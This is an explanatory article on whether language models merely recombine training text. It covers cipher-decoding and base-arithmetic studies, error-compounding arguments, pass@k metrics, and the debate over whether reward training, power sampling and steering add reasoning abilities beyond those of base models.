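The researchers set the temperature to 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the errors. They also tested the models on probable sentences with single words changed. When the right answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On messages like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

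All five models had gone through post-training. McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors to next-token training because it makes up most of a model's training, but they describe this as a conjecture. They also expect the same sensitivity in any system that models how likely texts are, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

### Combining evidence with expectation

These results show that probability affects the models' answers, but they don't fit a model that only recombines words. A shuffled sentence about a jungle of dogs almost certainly doesn't appear in the training text. A model that wrote only familiar continuations would always fail on such sentences, but GPT-4 got 13 per cent of them exactly right.

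McCoy and colleagues explain both the successes and the failures with Bayes' rule, which says that

p(answer | message) is proportional to p(message | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a possible answer, and the second measures how likely that answer is as text. If the model deciphered perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer but one, and the second wouldn't matter. An imperfect model leaves several answers possible, and the second factor then raises the probability of those that are more likely as text.

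Suppose a model has narrowed a word down to "chanted", which is right, and "changed". The deciphering favours "chanted" by 3 to 1, but "changed" is ten times as likely as "chanted" in such a sentence. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 10, so the right word gets a probability of 3/13, or 23 per cent. If the deciphering favours "chanted" by 100 to 1, the odds are 100 to 10 and the right word gets 91 per cent. The table also shows the cases where the right word is the more common one.

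| How strongly the deciphering favours the right word | Right word is ten times as likely as text | Right word is a tenth as likely as text |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 9% |
| 3 to 1 | 97% | 23% |
| 100 to 1 | 99.9% | 91% |

A model that uses only frequency (top row) has a large gap between common and rare answers, but so does a model that does some deciphering (middle row). The gap therefore doesn't show whether a model computes anything. Accuracy on the rare answers is a better guide, because it shows whether the model does better than frequency alone would allow.

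(The percentages are for a model that samples. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the word with the higher combined odds, so its accuracy depends on how often the deciphering outweighs the expectation.)

If this account is right, a model that can't decipher a message at all should fall back on familiar text. GPT-4 did this with a message in rot-10, a rare cipher. The correct answer was a sentence about a doctor of humanities, but GPT-4 wrote "To be or not to be". In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) deliberately removed the evidence. They gave small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, both base and post-trained, strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift fits random letters equally well, but each model still favoured some shifts. Cheng and colleagues treat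 evidence and expectation as logarithms of odds, which can be added. For example, ln 3 − ln 10 is −1.20, which corresponds to the same 23 per cent. They use this to describe the models' behaviour and don't claim that the models carry out Bayesian inference.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes is hard to explain by either calculation or familiarity with words alone, though it is only one example. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the model, which has had post-training, had to decipher "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. Moving each letter back three places gives "rakibo zlmqwe", which is meaningless, but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe". It got all six letters of the second string right, which it can't have done by recognising a word. In the first string, it replaced the last four letters and produced an English word.

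People misread in a similar way, so proofreaders miss wrong words that look like the ones they expect. McCoy and colleagues suspect that word probability would affect people less than models on ciphers, since people can follow an explicit rule, but they didn't test people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 42 open-weight models on everyday reasoning questions. The models' preferences between answers predicted which questions people got right. When a model's preference was one standard deviation stronger, people's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher. When three-word sequences were one standard deviation more frequent, accuracy was only half a point higher. People and models may both rely on patterns, but counts of short word sequences capture very little of what they share.

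### Changing the rule

The critics' better evidence comes from changing the rule rather than the answer. Rot-12 is no more complicated than rot-13, but rot-13 is over 100 times as common in web text. McCoy and colleagues tried all 25 shifts. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3 per cent of the time on every other shift. A general method for moving letters back by a given number of places would also work for 12, so GPT-4 seems to have learned a few particular ciphers, perhaps as tables of which letter or word stands for which. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method, but it still did best on 13.

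Models also did worse on other rare rules. They were better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. Several could apply (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly on (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use.

A table of letters for rot-13 would still decode messages nobody has written before, so these failures don't show that GPT-4 recombines its training text. They do support the claim that it relied on surface patterns, since its method didn't carry over to a nearly identical task. On most tasks, GPT-4's performance depended little on how common the *input* was. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which nobody can work out from a name.

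*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same kind of comparison with addition in different bases. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second place from the right stands for nine. To add 58 and 47 in base 9, we start with 8 + 7, which is fifteen, or one nine and six, so we write 6 and carry 1. Then 5 + 4 + 1 is ten, or one nine and one, so the answer is 116. In base 10, the same carrying procedure gives 105.

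The next table shows how often GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly.

| Instructions | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Work step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Work step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 understood the instruction by asking it which number comes next in each base. It was right 90 per cent of the time in base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only part of the drop.

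There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers in base 10, so a model could have stored them all. An early version of Claude looks like such a model, since it got 99.8 per cent of sums right in base 10 and 0.2 per cent in base 9. But it also failed about half of the checks on which number comes next in base 9, so it may not have been able to interpret "base 9".

GPT-4's results are harder to explain that way. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 2 per cent of the time in base 9, but GPT-4 reached 88 per cent after 16 examples. Examples in the context don't change a model's weights, so the trained network must already have contained most of what it needed. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. All four models they tested had gone through post-training. They left out open models because these often failed to follow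 the instructions.

### Later models, and base models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers, and was rewarded during post-training for solving problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it the same cipher messages. It deciphered 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was no smaller than GPT-4's.

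o1 had much less trouble with rare rules. It formed acronyms from second letters 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, though it used many more tokens for second letters. On probable sentences, it handled rot-12 about as well as rot-13. But it did better with the common rule when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all begin with "i" into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

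More recent work suggests that models struggle with rare ciphers partly because they don't find the right procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for writing better instructions, which improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, probably because the instructions tell the model what to do when it passes the end of the alphabet. Of the rot-13 errors analysed in *CipherBank* (2025), 38 per cent were wrong names and only 1.4 per cent were failures of reasoning. Names are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence, so knowing which words are likely helps little with them.

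Counting shows how quickly such tests can go out of date. McCoy and colleagues found that models counted the words in a list more accurately when the answer was a multiple of ten. In the letter-counting test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered 80.3 per cent of 3,000 questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. But *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that when seven models had to decide which of two letters appeared more often in a long sequence, their direct answers were often no better than a guess. The models relied too much on the last few letters, a position bias that word frequency doesn't explain. Reasoning first largely removed the problem. The models in both studies could reason before answering, an ability developers normally teach in post-training.

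The most relevant recent test for the argument about next-token training is *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026). It gave seven base models pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and checked whether the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. White and Arase built the pairs first from common words and then from words typically more than 100 times rarer. One of the pairs with rarer words was "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and the ungrammatical "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

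Rare words made the sentences much less probable but hardly affected how often the models chose the correct one. With common words, the models chose correctly in 76 to 79 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. With the rarest words, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. If the models' grasp of grammar had consisted of remembered word sequences, accuracy should have fallen much closer to 50 per cent, because sentences about antagonised reformists, for example, are rare.

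The models lost more accuracy when the choice depended on a fact about one particular word. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but "lolled" in place of "lugged" is not, because nobody can loll something. A model has to learn this separately for each verb, and it has seen rare verbs less often. Accuracy on agreement between words, as in "this reformist", held steady or rose slightly. A critic can still call agreement a surface pattern, since word endings usually show it. The test also compares two sentences with similarly rare words, so it doesn't show whether a base model would replace a rare right answer with a common wrong one, as GPT-4 did with "chanted".

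### Other reasons for a rare answer to be wrong

Rare answers may be harder for reasons other than frequency. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. McCoy and colleagues included the length of the input and output in their statistical tests, and a separate spelling test showed that the models could identify the letters in their tokens. Large numbers are rarer and harder to count to than small ones, but the added difficulty can't explain why models did better at counting 30 words than 29. Arithmetic problems in different bases are harder to match for difficulty. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have more digits on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

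A task may also be hard just because it is new. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested popular models on randomly generated language problems, and the models did worse than simple language models used as baselines. Nobody had written about these problems before, so the results don't show whether the models did badly because of a bias against rare words or because the rules were new.

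Published tests create the opposite error. Once researchers post their questions and answers online, later models may train on them, and the task is then no longer rare in the training data. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for instance, describes a dataset that pairs ordinary sums with sums in other bases, including base 9, and gives the answers. A new model that does well in base 9 may have learned from such data. Random strings like "udnler coptzh" reduce this risk because researchers can generate new ones for every test.

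High scores can also hide an effect of probability, because a model that gets everything right can't do better on common answers than on rare ones. This is why o1 scored higher with common rules than with rare ones only in harder tasks.

### Whether small errors add up

Yann LeCun's objection to next-token prediction also makes a forecast about errors. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

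(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, only 0.004 per cent of 1,000-token answers would be correct. That share would rise to 37 per cent at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and to 90 per cent at 0.01 per cent.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose a model writes ten answers of 1,000 tokens each. It misunderstands one question and gets 100 tokens of that answer wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per token, but 90 per cent of its answers are correct. Real error rates vary a lot with the text. For nine-word sentences, o1's accuracy on the cipher corresponds to an error rate of about 0.9 per cent per word when the sentence is probable and 8 per cent when it is improbable.

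The other assumption is that a model can't correct its errors. Suppose that a model makes an error on 1 per cent of tokens but corrects 99 per cent of these errors before it gives its final answer. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.01 per cent, and about 90 per cent of its 1,000-token answers are correct. Defenders of the formula can reply that *e* includes only errors the model never corrects. That makes the formula more plausible, but estimating *e* then requires measuring how often the model makes an error and fails to correct it.

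If errors simply accumulated, writing more before answering should make a model less accurate. In the 2026 letter-counting test, the six models' error rate fell from 19.7 to 0.7 per cent when they wrote out their reasoning. Older models sometimes behaved more as LeCun would expect. When Wu and colleagues asked for step-by-step work, GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 fell from 82 to 60 per cent, and Google's PaLM 2's accuracy in base 10 fell from 99 to 82 per cent. Extra steps help only if the model carries them out reliably or catches its mistakes.

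Longer problems can also be harder for other reasons. In *Counting on Thinking*, direct answers got worse as the sequences of letters grew longer, although a direct answer has almost no steps over which errors can build up. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds a limit of this kind in counting, where three models were reliable only up to 89, 115 and 352 identical items. To test whether the models were just bad at long procedures, the researchers also gave them tasks such as applying a long list of additions and subtractions to a starting number. The models completed these at lengths that rule out a general inability to follow many steps. They had trouble when they had to keep track of a value that they couldn't tie back to anything in the input. Letting them reason used many more tokens but didn't change the typical counting limit.

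The formula still matters for very long tasks. With an uncorrected error rate of 0.01 per cent per token, a model would get almost no 100,000-token answers entirely right. But this is a reliability problem that would also affect a system that recombines nothing, such as a faulty calculator.

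## Separating pre-training from the training added later

The recombination argument is about what next-token training produces alone, but the models most people use have also had a lot of additional training, called post-training. When Claude or ChatGPT solves a new problem, the ability may come from post-training, so the success is weak evidence about the base model. Likewise, a base model may respond to a question by writing another question, but that is no reason to expect a chatbot to do the same.

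### What reward training changes

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, called reward training below, replaces the next-token loss, which instruction tuning keeps. The model writes a whole answer, and a program gives that answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average reward.

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

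advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training changes the tokens' scores much as pre-training does, except that the model chose the tokens itself and the advantage multiplies the step. In the example "So long and thanks for", one pre-training step raised the score of "all" from 1.2 to 1.256. If the model had written "all" in its own answer, the same step would raise the score to 1.297 when the answer is right and lower it to 1.168 when it is wrong.

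During reward training, the model still outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, and a program still picks one token at a time, but no existing text supplies the correct next token. If writing "let me check that" tends to lead to correct answers, reward training can make the phrase far more probable than it was in the training text. "Next-token predictor" then still describes the form of the model's output, but the model has learned more than how to predict existing text.

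### Piper's argument and the reply to it

Kelsey Piper's 2026 article in The Argument uses this difference to argue that products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. To show what a pure predictor does, she gave the base version of GPT-2 the prompt "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a politician who was elected to Congress in 1887. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it wrote about a Mrs Taylor and her letters. Piper concludes that almost all of AI systems' intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pre-training.

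She also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text if someone asks for it. This counts against the idea that a chatbot always writes the most common phrase. But the chatbot may still be predicting from its whole context, since we should expect unusual words after a request for them.

One commenter replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training shifts the probabilities but almost all the information in the model comes from the base model. The commenter is right about the form of the output, and probably right that most of the factual knowledge comes from the base model. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new open model, Yandex also tested other developers' base models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base correctly answered 89.4 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, after seeing five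 worked examples, which can't have taught it those facts.

Even if all of a product's knowledge came from its base model, the product might still do more than recombine words. That depends on whether the base model does more than recombine words, which is the original question.

GPT-2 can't settle that question either. It dates from 2019, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 284 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Piper admits that it is a very weak predictor. Her prompt also gave it no sign that an answer should come next, so a much better base model might have continued the sentence similarly.

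### Giving a base model a fair test

In ordinary text, a question is often followed by something other than its answer. A tester can deal with this by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. For example, the prompt could list "President in 1863: Abraham Lincoln" and "President in 1905: Theodore Roosevelt", and end with "President in 1880:". The first two entries indicate that a president's name should come next.

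A worked example can raise a base model's score greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after one worked example that included the reasoning. Without examples, its scores on Yandex's reasoning tests, which included LiveCodeBench, stayed close to zero in every setting the company tried. Anyone who had tested it only without examples would have concluded that next-token training had taught it almost nothing about solving such problems.

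The choice of examples in the prompt also affects a base model's score. Yandex found that longer worked solutions generally improved base models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But on harder problems an example can lead a model to write too little reasoning, so for these Yandex gave no examples and sampled many answers. Its own model solved 50.5 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with an example and 60.4 per cent without one, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super solved 50.4 per cent with an example and 34.7 per cent without it. The two tests also used different temperatures. No single prompt suits every base model equally well, so a model may score low only because the prompt didn't suit it.

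A tester also has to find out what training a "base" model has had. Yandex's general pre-training used 17.5 trillion tokens, but the released model was then trained on another 280 billion tokens devoted to reasoning and tool use. That is under 2 per cent of the total, but it covers skills that many of the tests measure. A good result from this model is therefore poor evidence about what a model learns from ordinary web text.

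### What many attempts can show

Base models often make formatting mistakes or wander off the subject, so a single attempt can miss an ability they have. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem has probability *p* of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent.

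Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different pass@100 scores. Suppose one model always solves the same 5 problems out of 100 and never solves the others, while another has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 5 per cent, but the first model's pass@100 is still 5 per cent, while the second's is 99.4 per cent.

To get a stable estimate, researchers usually generate *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. They then calculate how often a random selection of *k* answers would contain at least one correct answer:

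pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If a model writes ten answers to a problem and two are right, there are 120 ways to choose three of the answers, and 56 of these contain only wrong ones. The model's pass@3 on that problem is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, random guessing has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programming tests are safer, because a random program would almost never pass a set of tests. For mathematics, someone has to read the reasoning to rule out lucky guesses.

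A high pass@k also doesn't mean that the model is useful. If five of 100 answers are correct, the user still has to work out which ones are right.

### Whether reward training adds abilities

Pass@k is at the centre of a dispute about how much reward training contributes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reward training. For the mathematics tests, they started with real base models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They gave both versions the same prompts without worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage.

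With one attempt, the reward-trained models did much better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

The researchers also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

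| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reward training more than doubled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, while the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts changed little at first and then fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model find solutions more reliably without giving it new ways to reason. In their results for the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

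Base models don't always end up ahead. When Yue and colleagues compared six methods of reward training, all six trained models solved more MATH-500 problems than the base model at 256 attempts, though only one to six more out of 500. In the programming tests, the starting models had already had post-training, so those results are weak evidence about base models.

The researchers checked how many of the correct answers to the hardest problems were guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard school-level word problems it got right. On the AIME, the researchers first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, then found valid solutions for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the reward-trained model's six.

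Such judgements are difficult. One of the two AIME solutions the paper prints as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then uses 805 for 437 + 2 × 234, which is also 100 too low, and subtracts one from the other. Its equation is correct, so the answer isn't a blind guess, even though the arithmetic is wrong.

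Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. This matters for the recombination argument because distillation normally uses the next-token loss. In this comparison, next-token training on worked solutions, unlike reward training, expanded what the model could do. So what a model learns from predicting tokens depends heavily on the text it predicts.

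### Better answers from the same weights

If reward training mostly makes good answers more probable, a different way of sampling might have a similar effect without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. The method aims to draw each answer in proportion to the fourth power of that probability.

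Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with step A or step B. Step A leads to one complete solution, with a probability of 0.4. Step B leads to two, each with a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 0.25, the program compares 0.4^4 with (0.3 + 0.3)^4 and begins with B 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4^4 with 0.3^4 + 0.3^4 and begins with A 61 per cent of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete solution.

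Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program approximates this. It writes a block of up to 192 tokens, then picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It chooses between the two versions using the base model's probabilities, with a correction for how it produced them. It does this ten times before extending the answer by another block. No step uses information about whether an answer is right. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

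The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The reward training used problems from the same source as MATH-500.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

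On MATH-500, lowering the temperature, which is an existing method, gave about two thirds of the gain from reward training, and power sampling gave 87 per cent. Power sampling's largest advantage over reward training in Karan and Du's results came with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model. Reward training had also made that model worse at programming, so the comparison overstates power sampling's advantage.

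In the Qwen experiment, more answers were correct when the program favoured those to which the base model assigned higher probability. The model's probabilities must therefore have carried information about correctness, which weakens the contrast between choosing probable words and getting answers right. Later work continues in this direction, including *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which proposes using the model's uncertainty to guide power sampling.

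Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of models, looking for internal differences between a base model and a version of it trained to reason at length. They used each trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its reasoning into between 5 and 15 types, which were meant to capture steps such as checking an earlier result. For each type, they then found a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

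Finally, they ran the two models side by side. When they disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which type of step was needed, and the program added the matching numbers to the base model. The base model still wrote the text. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

share recovered = (steered base model − base model) / (trained model − base model)

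These are the MATH-500 scores for the three pairs with 32 billion parameters.

| Later training | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Worked solutions, then reward training | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all sizes and three sets of problems, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for reward-trained models and 11 per cent for distilled ones. For the reward-trained pairs, the program changed only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. In two of these pairs, the researchers replaced the learned numbers with random ones of the same overall size, and the base model did worse than with no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation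 teaches it new ones.

This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings, but the base model had a lot of help from the trained model, which was running the whole time. The researchers had also used the trained model's choices to find the numbers for steering. Knowing when to check a result is arguably part of being able to reason, so reward training may have added more than the conclusion suggests. The researchers tested only mathematics, and they say the low figure for distilled models could be due to a weakness in their method.

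### Problems that the base model never solves

New abilities are hard to teach with reward training. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 66 per cent of the time when each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and 99 per cent of the time when the chance is 0.1 per cent.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems that it solved rarely or never. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these, then used reward training on a wider range of problems. They did this three times, choosing new problems for the improved model each time.

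Reward training with some solutions supplied by a teacher raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models on three sets of mathematics problems. With ordinary reward training, it fell by 0.5 points. A procedure that includes reward training can therefore go beyond what the starting model could do in 256 attempts. This doesn't show that rewards alone can, because supplying the missing solutions is a small amount of distillation. At least three of the five models that Cai and colleagues call base models had already had post-training. The researchers also mention other work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training did expand what models could solve, so the question remains open.

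Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be "already there". A softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so even an untrained network would write a correct proof with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice. Whether an ability counts as already there then depends on the length of the task. If a base model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and reward training raises this to 95 per cent, the base model could still solve short tasks in a feasible number of attempts, but the trained model could solve much longer ones.

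| Length of solution | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After reward training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 steps | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 36% |

In both rows, reward training has only made the same steps more reliable. But on the longer task, the base model would almost never succeed, so the trained model would seem to have a new ability. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how both sides could be right. For the same reason, we can't use results on short mathematics problems to judge how much reward training contributes to work that takes hours.

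### What current products do

Today's products differ most from a program that continues text when they carry out long tasks. In Piper's article, Claude found a base model that would run on her laptop and installed it within five minutes. When a video game whose code it was editing for her crashed, Claude found the latest screenshot on her desktop, read the error message and changed the code, and the game then worked. One of her commenters had a worse experience when he asked Claude to add a major feature to a project. Some of the bugs took so long to track down that he thought the work had taken at least as long as it would have without Claude.

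Claude received extensive training after pre-training, and in these cases it could also run programs and read the results. Its successes are evidence that such products do more than recombine words, but they don't show what next-token training achieves alone.

Some of the newest results for models released as base models come from a mathematics tournament held in February 2026. With 32 attempts at each problem and no worked examples, Yandex's model solved 96.9 per cent of the problems, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base 87.9 per cent and Nemotron 3 Super 66.7 per cent. Some of Yandex's score comes from its model's reasoning stage, and a model released later in the year may have been trained on the published solutions. Before testing base models on tasks that involve using tools, Yandex trained each of them on the same set of examples, because base models aren't adapted to that kind of work.
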